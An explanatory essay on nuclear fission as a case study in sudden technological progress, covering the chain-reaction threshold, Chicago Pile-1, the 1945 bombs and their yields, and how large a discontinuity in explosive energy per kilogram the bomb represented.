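# Nuclear fission as a case of sudden technological change: first demonstration, performance jump and military value

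## Three measures of suddenness and the basics of fission

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium, into smaller parts. It releases a great deal of energy, which people have used in bombs and power stations since the 1940s. The two uses developed at very different speeds. The United States set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and dropped an atomic bomb on the Japanese city of Hiroshima three weeks later, on 6 August. The first nuclear reactor had already run in Chicago on 2 December 1942, but 21 years passed before an American utility, Jersey Central Power and Light, ordered a reactor because it expected the electricity to cost less than electricity from coal.

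People who study the pace of technology return to this case because few advances have been so abrupt. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace examined 37 technological trends and found ten events, including nuclear weapons, that each clearly outdid a century of earlier progress. Her research group, AI Impacts, collected such events to help judge how likely abrupt progress in AI is. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and officials regularly compare the development of nuclear weapons with the possible arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field.

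### What "sudden" can mean

A technology can be sudden in at least three ways. The first demonstration is the first time it works at all. A performance jump is a rise in some technical measure, such as energy per kilogram, far above its earlier trend. A value jump is a sudden rise in what the technology is worth to its users, for example for winning a war or selling electricity.

Suppose a laboratory builds the first battery of a new chemical type. This is a first demonstration, but the battery holds less energy than an ordinary one and fails after ten charges. Eight years later, an engineer gets the same chemistry to store four times as much energy per kilogram as any battery on sale. This is a performance jump, but the battery costs as much as a house, so hardly anyone buys it. Then a manufacturer finds a way to make it cheaply, and within a year every delivery company wants a fleet that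 runs on it. This is a value jump, and it happens without a new demonstration or any gain in energy per kilogram.

One real case is the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump that Grace puts at roughly 400 years of progress in ship size. Its owners apparently never filled its holds, and it lost money for years. The light bulb is an opposite case. Inventors had made bulbs before Thomas Edison's laboratory did, but according to The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, the earlier ones cost too much or burned out too soon to be practical.

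The first version of a technology normally seems to be feeble. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, an essay from AI Impacts, offers a reason: people trying to reach a milestone improve the one property it requires and neglect the others. For example, a team converting a First World War bomber to cross the Atlantic will give up bomb load for range. The essay's clearest exception is the first nuclear weapon, whose builders needed to make something usable, quickly and in secret, from extremely scarce materials. The pattern rests on examples that had come to the group's attention, not on a systematic check, so it only loosely establishes what is normal, but that is enough to make the bomb look unusual.

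Performance jumps have a convenient unit. AI Impacts, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, expresses the size of a jump as the number of years by which an advance came ahead of the date that the earlier trend implied. A jump of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large. Take the battery again, and suppose that energy per kilogram had been rising by 2 percent a year. A fourfold gain then equals

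ln 4 / ln 1.02 ≈ 70 years

of progress at once. Had batteries been improving by 7 percent a year, the same gain would equal only about 20 years. A jump can therefore be large in years because the advance was great, because the earlier progress was slow, or both.

Suddenness also depends on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, which worked for about a month in 1858, took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, while a ship took over a week. This was an enormous jump for short messages, but Grace calculates that anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea. The choice of measure matters for nuclear weapons too. AI Impacts, in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, found a jump in energy per kilogram equal to about seven thousand years of progress at the previous rate, but no clear gain in energy per dollar.

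The date of the first demonstration also depends on what one chooses to count. The War Department announced Trinity as "the first man-made atomic explosion", and for a history of weapons that is the natural starting point. But the Chicago reactor had demonstrated a chain reaction more than two and a half years earlier, and chemists in Berlin had recognized fission four years before that. The contrast between three weeks for the bomb and two decades for electric power is partly a result of this choice, because it counts the bomb from a bomb test and power from a physics experiment. The contrast is smaller on a fair count, but it remains. Counting both from December 1942, the bomb took two years and eight months to reach use in war, while it took 21 years for a utility to choose a reactor on price. If power is counted from December 1951, when a reactor in Idaho first generated electricity,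 the wait is still 12 years.

### Fission and the chain reaction

An atom has a tiny, heavy nucleus of protons and neutrons, with electrons around it. The number of protons determines which element it is. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Every uranium atom has 92 protons. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, with 146 neutrons, and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, with 143, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history of the American wartime bomb program.

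Just before Christmas 1938, the radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium among the products of bombarding uranium with neutrons. Barium has only 56 protons, so it could hardly have come from a small change to a uranium nucleus. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch concluded that the nucleus had broken in two. Frisch borrowed the word "fission" from biology, where it means cell division. Gosling notes that the physicist Enrico Fermi had produced fission in Italy in 1934 without recognizing it.

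The energy from fission comes from a small loss of mass. Medium-weight nuclei hold their protons and neutrons together more tightly than the heaviest nuclei do, so when a uranium nucleus splits, the products weigh slightly less in total than the original. The difference appears as energy, at first mostly in the motion of the fragments and then as heat. Coal fires and conventional explosives release much less energy because they rearrange only the outer electrons of atoms. If every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 split, less than one gram of mass would disappear. *Statement Of The Problem*, the second chapter of physicist Henry Smyth's 1945 report for the US government, gives the energy released as equal to that of about 20,000 short tons of TNT.

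To be useful, fission had to sustain itself as well as release energy. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei with protons, and each split released energy. But such experiments always used far more energy than they produced, because one split did not cause another. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* compares a self-sustaining reaction to the spread of a fire, in which a match heats the fuel beside it, and that fuel burns and heats more fuel.

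Fission can spread from one nucleus to another because each split releases neutrons, usually two or three. A neutron can hit another nucleus and split it, and when this keeps happening it is called a chain reaction. Many neutrons cause no further fission because they escape from the material or a nucleus absorbs them without splitting. Physicists call the average number of new fissions that each fission causes the multiplication factor, or k. The reaction sustains itself when k is at least 1.

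Fissile material is material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The two kinds that mattered in the 1940s were uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Uranium-235 is hard to concentrate because it is chemically identical to the uranium-238 around it. Plutonium-239 forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and chemists can separate it from the uranium because it is a different element. Producing either material required industrial plants of a kind nobody had built before.

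### Reactors and bombs

A reactor is a device for holding a chain reaction at a steady rate. Operators control the rate by inserting materials that absorb neutrons. The Chicago reactor had natural uranium spread through blocks of graphite, which slowed the neutrons and so made them much better at splitting uranium-235. A power station uses the heat from the reaction to make steam and drive a generator.

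In a bomb, the chain reaction is uncontrolled. It has to grow extremely fast because the energy it releases drives the material apart, which ends the reaction. Fast growth requires concentrated fissile material and fast neutrons. Gosling explains that physicists in 1940 already understood that a chain reaction with slow neutrons would make a poor weapon, because the metal might blow itself apart early and do little damage. A reactor therefore works differently from a bomb, and having a working reactor did not mean that a bomb was nearly complete.

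A controlled chain reaction was also still far from a working power station. Smyth compared the technical gap between such a reaction and its large-scale use, either for power or as an explosive, to the gap between the discovery of fire and the steam locomotive. The comparison was fair to both uses, but the wartime program had reason to hurry only with the explosive. A few bombs might decide the war, and Smyth wrote that their expected military advantages were "far more spectacular" than those of a power plant. The large reactors that the program built at Hanford, in Washington State, were for making plutonium and generated no electricity.

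### The two bombs of 1945

The program produced two bomb designs. The gun-type bomb used uranium-235. Its designers had hoped to use the same mechanism for plutonium, but in 1944 they found that it would not work, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*. They turned to implosion, a new, complex and uncertain method in which the bomb compresses its plutonium.

Trinity tested the implosion bomb. The Department of Energy's *The Trinity Test* gives its yield as 21 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 metric tons of TNT, or about 4.2 trillion joules. Little Boy, the bomb that destroyed much of Hiroshima on 6 August, was a uranium gun-type bomb, and nobody had tested its complete design. Fat Man, the second implosion bomb, fell on Nagasaki on 9 August.

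The program left the uranium bomb untested because its scientists had high confidence in the gun-type design and had only enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, which a test would have used up. By contrast, they expected to have several plutonium bombs. Most of Little Boy, the uranium bomb, left for the Pacific on 14 July, two days before the Trinity test of the plutonium design.

The famous three weeks run from the test of one bomb design to the use of another. The implosion bomb was first used 24 days after its first test, Trinity. The gun-type bomb, which the United States used first, had no such interval because its first full demonstration was the attack on Hiroshima. Trinity did show that a fission explosion was possible, which some scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed both bombs, had continued to doubt in private, but it did not test the gun-type mechanism.

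### Timeline, 1938 to 1957

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann find barium in uranium after bombarding it with neutrons |
| October 1939 | President Franklin Roosevelt approves government research on uranium |
| 2 December 1942 | The first reactor sustains a chain reaction in Chicago |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity, the first nuclear explosion (plutonium implosion bomb) |
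| 6 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima (uranium gun-type bomb) |
| 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Nagasaki (plutonium implosion bomb) |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union explodes its first nuclear device |
| December 1951 | An experimental reactor in Idaho generates electricity |
| June 1954 | A reactor at Obninsk, in the Soviet Union, begins to supply a power grid |
| December 1957 | The Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania begins to supply electricity |

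## Why a chain reaction starts at a threshold

The first reactor resulted from many small improvements: purer uranium, purer graphite, better spacing between them and, at the end, more layers of both. For more than a year, these changes raised k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, by a few percent at a time and produced nothing anyone could use. The neutron count then rose sharply as the last few layers brought k close to 1, and the reaction began to sustain itself when k reached 1.

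### The arithmetic of k

Suppose that a small radioactive source releases 1,000 neutrons inside a block of uranium and graphite, and that k is 0.9. Those neutrons lead to 900 in the next generation, then 810, then 729, and so on until the reaction dies out. The total comes to 10,000. In general, the block multiplies the source by

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

Each neutron from an outside source leads to an average total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, including itself, where k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. This total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Raising k from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore adds far more neutrons than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. But as long as k is below 1, the reaction stops soon after the source is removed.

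When k is above 1, each generation of neutrons is larger than the one before, and n generations multiply the number of neutrons by kⁿ even without a source. A block with a k of 0.9994 multiplies the neutrons from a source about 1,700 times and then levels off, whereas in a block with a k of 1.0006 the number keeps growing until someone intervenes or the heat stops the reaction.

Whether a chain reaction sustains itself depends on the size of the block as well as its material, because neutrons escape through the surface. A larger block has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. Physicists therefore use two values of k, one for the material, calculated as if the block were infinitely large, and a lower effective k for a block of actual size. If the material's k is above 1, a large enough block will sustain a reaction, but no amount of a material with a k below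 1 will.

### Measuring k in small piles

Fermi called his assemblies piles because they were heaps of bricks, and the word became the wartime name for a reactor. In *Piles of piles*, Cameron Reed (2020) counted about 90 that scientists in six countries built between 1939 and 1946. Most could never have sustained a chain reaction. Many of the American ones were "exponential piles", which Fermi devised to find a material's k without building a full reactor.

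An exponential pile was a column of graphite and uranium with a neutron source near the bottom. The neutrons thinned out with height as they leaked through the sides, and Fermi's group measured how fast. If the uranium more than replaced the neutrons that the material absorbed, the density fell more slowly than leakage alone would make it fall. The formula is

k − 1 = L² (2π²/a² − 1/b²)

where a is the effective width of the column, b is the height over which the neutron density falls by a factor of e (about 2.72), and L is a measure of how far neutrons travel before something absorbs them. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, a declassified report on the first reactor, gives the figures for a column from 1942. Its effective width was 256.9 cm, L² was 712 cm² and b came out at 62.7 cm, so k was 1.032. Had k been exactly 1, b would have been 57.8 cm. A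 difference of five centimeters was enough to show that a large pile of this material would run.

The first exponential pile gave a disappointing k of 0.87. In *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* (1974), his memoir of Fermi's group, Herbert Anderson recalls that the group built the pile at Columbia University after enough material had arrived in September 1941, and that members of the football team packed the heavy uranium oxide into cans. The group blamed the iron in the cans for a few percent of the loss and impurities in the oxide for a few percent more. They pressed the next batch of oxide into solid lumps, left out the cans and reached 0.918. The work then moved to the University of Chicago, where very pure oxide brought k above 1 in July 1942.

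A pile's critical size, at which it just sustains a reaction, depends on how far the k of the material exceeds 1. For a sphere the critical radius is approximately

R = πL/√(k − 1)

The table applies this formula to the group's results, taking L² as 700 cm² throughout. The first five values of k come from Reed and the last two from Fermi.

| Date | Material | k of the material | Critical radius |
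|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Uranium oxide in iron cans | 0.87 | None |
| Spring 1942 | Pressed oxide without cans | 0.918 | None |
| July 1942 | Purer oxide | 1.004 | 13 m |
| August 1942 | A different oxide of uranium | 1.014 | 7.0 m |
| October 1942 | Oxide with some layers of uranium metal | 1.035 | 4.4 m |
| Autumn 1942 | Oxide in purer graphite | 1.039 | 4.2 m |
| Autumn 1942 | Uranium metal in the purest graphite | 1.07 | 3.1 m |

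By July 1942, a chain reaction was possible in principle, but only in a sphere 26 meters across, with about fifty times the volume of the reactor that the group built in November. Increasing k by a few percent made the reactor small enough to fit in a squash court.

### Chicago Pile-1

The squash court was under the stands of the university's football field. Work on the pile began on 16 November 1942. Two crews worked twelve-hour shifts, each usually adding two layers. Layers of solid graphite alternated with layers that held lumps of uranium, and the crews put the best materials near the center, where the neutrons were densest. The finished pile was a flattened sphere almost 8 meters wide and about 6 meters high. It contained 385.5 short tons of graphite, about 40 tons of uranium oxide and 6 tons of uranium metal.

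From the 15th layer on, the crews measured the neutrons regularly as the pile grew. Fermi knew that if the k of the material were exactly 1, the activity at the center would rise in proportion to the square of the pile's effective radius. He therefore divided the squared radius by the activity. The ratio would stay constant if k were 1, and if k were higher it would fall to zero at the critical size. These are some of the readings in Fermi's report:

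| Layers completed | Neutron activity (counts per minute) | Squared radius divided by activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | Grows without limit | – |

The ratio in the last column fell steadily as the pile grew and pointed to a critical size at about the 56th layer. Someone who saw only the activity might have expected little from this pile until the last few days, because the 21 layers after the 15th added 428 counts per minute, while the three layers after the 51st added 8,000.

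Anderson, who ran the night shift, could tell in advance that the pile would be ready on the night of 1 December. Fermi had made him promise to take the reading, lock the control strips in place and go to bed. The strips were wood covered with cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, and any one of them could stop the reaction.

The next day a colleague drew out the last strip in steps. At each step Fermi predicted the next reading with a slide rule. With all the cadmium out, the effective k was about 1.0006. The k of the materials averaged about 1.054, so neutrons leaking through the surface accounted for the loss of nearly all the excess over 1.

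The pile reached about half a watt, less than a flashlight bulb uses, before the group inserted the safety rods. Ten days later they ran it at 200 watts. To reach that power, they only had to let the reaction double eight or nine more times, without better materials or a higher k. They went no higher because the pile had no shield and people were in the street outside.

### Delayed neutrons

With k at 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in

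ln 2 / 0.0006 ≈ 1,155 generations

How fast a chain reaction grows depends on the length of a generation. In a graphite pile, most neutrons slow down and cause another fission within roughly a thousandth of a second. If every neutron did so that quickly, Chicago Pile-1 would have doubled its power about fifty times a minute, and nobody could have controlled it by sliding strips of wood in and out.

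The chain reaction was manageable because some neutrons arrive late. About 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 come from the radioactive decay of the fragments, on average more than ten seconds after fission. Averaged over all neutrons, this delay lengthens a generation to nearly a tenth of a second. At 0.1 second each, the 1,155 generations needed for the intensity to double take just under two minutes. The real pile was somewhat quicker, as Fermi reported that its intensity doubled about every minute, which implies an effective generation of about 0.05 second.

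To run the pile, an operator pulled out the last strip, waited a few minutes for the intensity to reach the desired level and pushed the strip back to the critical position. If the strip was a centimeter off, the intensity took about four hours to change by a factor of e (about 2.7). Moving the strip slightly now and then corrected for changes in air pressure. The group had built an automatic regulator but hardly used it because control by hand was easy.

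Delayed neutrons provide this protection only while the chain reaction needs them to keep going. If k exceeds 1 by more than their share of all fission neutrons, about 0.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. At a k of 1.01, a graphite pile would double its power in about a fifth of a second. Chicago Pile-1 went less than a tenth of the way from the first threshold, k = 1, to this more dangerous one. Delayed neutrons cannot slow the reaction in a bomb, because the explosion is over before they appear.

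### Was there one missing component?

A technology can also arrive suddenly when somebody finds the one part it was missing. For nuclear energy, the obvious candidate is fission itself. The idea of a chain reaction was already more than five years old when Hahn and Strassmann found barium in their uranium.

The idea of a nuclear chain reaction came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London. In the fall of 1933 he read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed talk of atomic energy on an industrial scale as "moonshine". As Anderson tells it, Szilard was crossing a street soon afterward when he realized that Rutherford might be wrong, because an element that released two neutrons whenever one neutron split it could keep a reaction going. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent setting out the laws of such a reaction, and he assigned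 it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

Szilard had the theory but had not found an element that would work. His first candidate was beryllium, which physicists wrongly believed to be unstable. He then studied others and, according to Physics Today (1976), had not quite reached uranium when he heard about fission.

Niels Bohr brought the news to New York on 16 January 1939. Nine days later, Anderson and his colleagues at Columbia used an oscilloscope to detect the bursts of energy from splitting uranium. A chain reaction also required fission to release new neutrons, which nobody had yet shown. By the middle of March, Fermi's group and Hans von Halban, Frédéric Joliot and Lew Kowarski in Paris had evidence of these neutrons. Szilard and Walter Zinn, working on another floor of Fermi's building, found them by a different method. Several teams took the next step within weeks, and at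 least one physicist had been waiting for the chance, which is good evidence for the missing-component view.

Physicists still needed to know how many extra neutrons there were, and how many a device could lose and still sustain a chain reaction. Anderson, Fermi and Szilard (1939), in *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium*, tried to find out with 52 cans that held about 200 kg of uranium oxide. They stood the cans around a neutron source in a tank of manganese solution. Manganese becomes radioactive when it captures neutrons, so they could compare the total number of neutrons with and without uranium by stirring the tank and testing a sample.

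With the uranium in place, the total was about 10 percent higher. Since the uranium had absorbed about half of the source's neutrons, it must have emitted about 60 for every 50 it absorbed, or 1.2 per neutron absorbed. The three physicists raised the estimate to perhaps 1.5 after allowing for neutrons that uranium captured before they had fully slowed down.

With a yield of 1.5 neutrons, a chain reaction can lose one neutron in three and still continue. In the tank, hydrogen in the water absorbed some neutrons, and uranium-238 captured others as they slowed down. The paper concluded that a chain reaction was possible if something could slow the neutrons without absorbing many of them. Whether water could do so remained "an open question". Ordinary water was later found to absorb too many neutrons for a chain reaction in natural uranium.

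The group found that it could save neutrons by gathering the uranium into lumps, which reduced capture by uranium-238, and by replacing water with graphite. In July 1939 Szilard argued for starting a large graphite experiment at once, though he had little evidence that it would work. A test on one and a half tons of graphite in early 1940 showed that graphite was a good choice. Even so, Smyth's *Statement Of The Problem* records that physicists still could not decide by the summer of 1940 whether a chain reaction was possible.

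Much of the remaining problem was supply. According to the Smyth Report, one of the three main questions in June 1940 was whether anyone could obtain the materials in sufficient purity and quantity. Fermi later judged that this had probably been the greatest single difficulty in the whole development. Differences in purity affected k. When his group changed only the brand of graphite in an otherwise identical pile, k rose by 0.7 percent.

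German physicists had the same discoveries to work from and never built a working reactor. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured how far neutrons diffuse through graphite and got 35 cm instead of about 50, probably because his sample was impure. The German program gave up on graphite for slowing neutrons and relied on scarce heavy water from Norway. Its last pile, in a cave at Haigerloch in southern Germany, had 664 uranium cubes hanging in a tank of heavy water. In a 2009 computer analysis that Reed describes, Italian engineers estimated its k at about 0.85, which means it would multiply a neutron source less than sevenfold.

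Allied bombing and low priority also held the Germans back, so their failure doesn't reliably show how hard the remaining steps were. It does show that fission and secondary neutrons were not enough for a reactor. If I had to choose, I would say fission was the missing component for starting the research, but a reactor still required several more, most of which came gradually.

### Gradual progress and abrupt output

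The threshold explains why a little more graphite and uranium made such a difference on the last day of building, but it does not show that progress toward the threshold was sudden. The k of the group's oxide piles rose from 0.87 to 1.039 in a little over a year, as the physicists made changes whose effects they could measure one by one. In December 1941 Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago work, set a target of 1 October 1942 for a chain reaction, and the group achieved it two months late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has used Chicago Pile-1 as an analogy for AI that improves itself. What the analogy suggests about AI also depends on whether one looks at k or at the neutron count.

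Crossing the threshold did not bring much useful power, which depended on shielding and cooling that engineers had to develop in stages. The next large step was an air-cooled reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which started in November 1943 and reached 500 kilowatts within a week. Its fans then limited how much heat it could shed. The water-cooled Hanford reactors were each designed to produce 250 megawatts.

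The first Hanford reactor started in September 1944, but xenon, a product of fission, was soon absorbing too many neutrons. The operators had to add fuel, and the reactor did not reach full power until February 1945. It then produced 500 million times as much power as Chicago Pile-1 had on its first day, 26 months earlier.

The threshold also meant that the builders of the first nuclear weapon could not start with a tiny working version and scale it up. A chemist can test a new conventional explosive a gram at a time and make larger charges as the results improve, but a gram of uranium-235 or plutonium will not explode because too many neutrons escape from it.

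## How large the jump in explosive energy was

The first nuclear weapons were far more powerful than any earlier bomb because a very small nuclear explosive does not work. The size of the jump depends on the measure. A kilogram of uranium-235 can release about 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. The complete Hiroshima bomb released about 3,400 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT, but its blast covered only about 140 times the area per ton of bomb. Energy per dollar may not have improved at all by 1945.

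### Energy per kilogram

The figure of 20 million comes from comparing one molecule with one nucleus. A molecule of TNT releases about 10 electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single atoms) when it explodes, while a uranium-235 nucleus releases about 200 million when it splits. The two have nearly the same mass, 227 and 235 atomic units, so the ratio is about the same for a kilogram of each. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules, while a kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million.

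No bomb comes near this limit. The Hiroshima bomb weighed 4,400 kg, and less than one kilogram of its uranium split, according to the encyclopedia article *Little Boy*. With a yield of 15 kilotons, its energy per kilogram was

15,000,000 kg of TNT / 4,400 kg ≈ 3,400

times that of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb, at 21 kilotons and 4,670 kg, comes to about 4,500. The Nuclear Museum lists a slightly higher weight, about 4,900 kg, which would make it 4,300.

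These ratios compare a complete atomic bomb with bare TNT, but a conventional bomb's weight also includes its case, fuze and tail. The heaviest conventional bomb of the war, the British Grand Slam, weighed about 10,000 kg and yielded the equivalent of 6.6 tons of TNT, or 0.66 kg of TNT per kilogram of bomb. The Hiroshima bomb released about 5,200 times as much energy per kilogram as the Grand Slam, and the Nagasaki bomb about 6,800 times as much.

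Comparison with the Grand Slam slightly overstates the jump, because that bomb carried the extra weight of a thick steel case that let it penetrate the ground before exploding. Thin-cased blast bombs of the period were up to three-quarters explosive by weight. Compared with a bomb that was three-quarters TNT, the Hiroshima bomb released about 4,500 times as much energy per kilogram, and the Nagasaki bomb about 6,000 times as much.

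In total energy, the largest explosion before 1945 was much closer to the Hiroshima bomb. On 6 December 1917 the French cargo ship *Mont-Blanc*, loaded with explosives, caught fire after a collision in the harbor of Halifax, Nova Scotia, and blew up. The explosion released about 2.9 kilotons and killed about 1,800 people. The Hiroshima bomb released only about five times as much energy, but it fitted in an airplane, while no bomber in 1945 could have lifted even one percent of the *Mont-Blanc*'s cargo.

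| Measure | Before Hiroshima | Hiroshima bomb | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram of material that reacts | TNT: 4.2 million joules | Uranium-235: 8 × 10¹³ joules | About 20 million times |
| TNT equivalent per kilogram of complete bomb | Grand Slam: 0.66 kg | 3,400 kg | About 5,200 times |
| Yield of one bomb | Grand Slam: 6.6 tons | 15,000 tons | About 2,300 times |
| Yield of one accidental explosion or bomb | Halifax: 2,900 tons | 15,000 tons | About 5 times |

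### How well the yields are known

Scientists had to infer the yields from the effects of the explosions. At Trinity, Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed and estimated 10 kilotons from how far they moved. According to *Fermi at Trinity* (2021), this was a lower bound, about 40 percent of the modern value, because the paper's movement did not reflect the energy the explosion radiated away.

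Chemical analysis gave a better estimate. A plutonium explosion leaves behind unsplit plutonium and fragments of the nuclei that split, and chemists can calculate from their proportions how much of the plutonium reacted. Herbert Anderson collected debris using a lead-lined army tank, and the Los Alamos chemists arrived at about 18 kilotons. Their samples varied by around 20 percent, partly because different elements condensed differently from the fireball. The usual figure of 21 kilotons appears to come from a later revision by Charles Browne, who led the Los Alamos radiochemists in 1963 and drew on the 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll.

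For decades nobody could repeat the original measurement, because the most useful fragments had decayed within months. In *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021) instead measured what the fragments had decayed into. Trinity had melted the desert sand into a glass called trinitite, trapping radioactive zirconium inside. The zirconium decayed into stable molybdenum, which changed the natural mix of molybdenum isotopes by a few hundredths of a percent. The team calculated a yield of 24.8 ± 2 kilotons from 13 samples.

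A more recent estimate looks much lower, at 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, based it on gamma rays from four pieces of trinitite. They attribute this yield to the plutonium core alone, whereas the total also includes fission in the surrounding uranium. An earlier model had assigned about 14.5 of the 21 kilotons to the core. They also acknowledge that their estimate is too low because it relies on cesium, which is more volatile than plutonium and so less likely to end up in the glass. Two earlier cesium studies had given 13 and 40 kilotons. The work of Selby and colleagues is better evidence for the total, because zirconium condenses in much the same way as plutonium.

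The Hiroshima yield is harder to establish. There was no test of the same design to compare it with, and a faulty developing machine ruined the film of the fireball. Estimates ranged from 6 to 23 kilotons. *The Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki Nuclear Explosions* (Malik, 1985) combines evidence from pressure gauges dropped by parachute, charred wood on a rooftop shrine, radiation damage in roof tiles and radioactivity in sulfur. These sources gave yields between 14 and 17 kilotons.

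Malik also compared the damage in the two cities. In each, investigators had found the distance at which 10 to 20 percent of empty four-gallon gasoline cans were still undamaged. It was 1.74 km in Hiroshima and 1.95 km in Nagasaki. The distance at which blast causes a given kind of damage grows as the cube root of the yield, so the Hiroshima yield was about

21 × (1.74/1.95)³ ≈ 15 kilotons

Malik estimated the yield of the Hiroshima bomb at 15 kilotons, with an error of at most 20 percent, and that of the Nagasaki bomb at 21 kilotons, within 10 percent. The Hiroshima bomb therefore released about 2,700 to 4,100 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, and the Nagasaki bomb about 4,000 to 4,900 times as much. If the Nagasaki bomb's yield matched the new estimate for Trinity, which tested the same design, its ratio would be about 5,300.

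### The jump in years

AI Impacts' estimate of seven thousand years of progress is based on energy per kilogram. The group took its data from an online timeline of explosives and a Wikipedia table of their strength relative to TNT. It left out many improvements between the years 800 and 1942, after checking that no explosive before the nuclear bomb was stronger than hexanitrobenzene. These omissions have little effect on the estimate, because the calculation assumes exponential growth and depends mainly on the trend's start and end points.

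Round numbers give nearly the same answer. Gunpowder, at the start of the trend, is about 0.5 times as strong as TNT, and hexanitrobenzene, at the end, about 1.8 times. That is

log₂(1.8/0.5) ≈ 1.85 doublings in 1,142 years

or one doubling about every 617 years. The Nagasaki bomb, at 4,500, then added

log₂(4,500/1.8) ≈ 11.3 doublings

at once, and 11.3 × 617 is about 7,000 years.

Uncertainty about the yields makes little difference to this result. Using the Hiroshima bomb instead of the Nagasaki bomb would reduce it by about 250 years, and raising the estimate of the Nagasaki yield to 24.8 kilotons would add about 150.

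The choice of trend matters much more. AI Impacts also tried a straight line and an exponential trend that left out gunpowder, and reports that the jump still came to more than 3,000 years. With the round numbers above, a straight line rising by about 0.001 a year would take about four million years to reach 4,500.

A trend that starts later gives a much smaller jump. Gunpowder was still the standard explosive in 1840, and chemists found nitroglycerin, TNT and the other strong explosives within about a century after that. If all 1.85 doublings took place between 1840 and 1942, there was one every 55 years, and the bomb was only about 600 years ahead of the trend. This rate seems to better reflect how fast chemists were improving explosives when the war began. Six hundred years is still well over the 100 that AI Impacts requires for a large discontinuity, but the figure of 7,000 is so high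 largely because it includes the thousand years in which gunpowder had no serious rival.

The jump was large mainly because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. The chain reaction also contributed by ruling out very small first versions. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* does not settle how much weaker the first working bombs could have been, but even a much weaker bomb would have greatly outperformed TNT. At one percent of its actual yield, the Nagasaki bomb would still have released about 45 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT.

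The first nuclear weapons were crude by later standards, as most first versions are, but they were still thousands of times better than the best chemical bomb. Wellerstein (2013), in *Kilotons per kilogram*, calls the Hiroshima weapon "a very crude nuclear bomb". Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, gives the best ratio to TNT as 4,500 in 1945 and 5 million in 1960, another ten doublings in 15 years. By 1960, hydrogen bombs drew much of their energy from fusing light nuclei.

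### From energy to destroyed area

A bomb with 15,000 times the energy does not destroy 15,000 times the area. The energy spreads through a volume of air, much of it above the city, and buildings near the center receive far more than it takes to flatten them. Since the radius of a given level of blast damage grows as the cube root of the yield, the area grows as the yield to the power 2/3. Compared with a one-ton burst, the Hiroshima bomb covered

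15,000^(2/3) ≈ 608

times the area. The bomb weighed 4.4 metric tons, so it covered about 140 times as much area per ton of bomb. For the Nagasaki bomb, the same calculation gives about 160.

This comparison treats a ton of conventional bombs as equivalent to one burst of a ton of TNT, which is about right for the bombs aircraft usually carried. A 500-pound bomb that is half TNT contains about 0.11 tons of it and covers 0.23 times the area of a one-ton burst. A ton of these bombs is 4.4 bombs, which together cover almost exactly the same area as the one-ton burst. The Grand Slam was much less efficient because it concentrated its energy in one place. It weighed ten tons but covered only about 3.5 times the area of a one-ton burst. Per ton of bomb, the Hiroshima weapon covered nearly 400 times as much area as the Grand Slam would have if it had exploded in the air.

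The US War Department made a similar calculation in *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* (1947), estimating that 20,000 tons of TNT in one explosion did as much blast damage as 800 to 900 tons in smaller, well-spaced charges. The 2/3 rule gives the same result if each smaller charge contains 1.3 to 1.8 tons.

Heat and radiation added to the damage from the blast. The heat reaching a surface falls roughly with the square of the distance, so in perfectly clear air the area exposed to a given amount of heat would grow in proportion to the yield, but real air absorbs some of the heat. The War Department reported burns on unprotected skin as far as 13,000 feet (4 km) from an explosion, and lethal radiation to an average of 3,000 feet (0.9 km) from the point beneath it. Serious damage covered between 3.5 and 7 square miles in the two cities.

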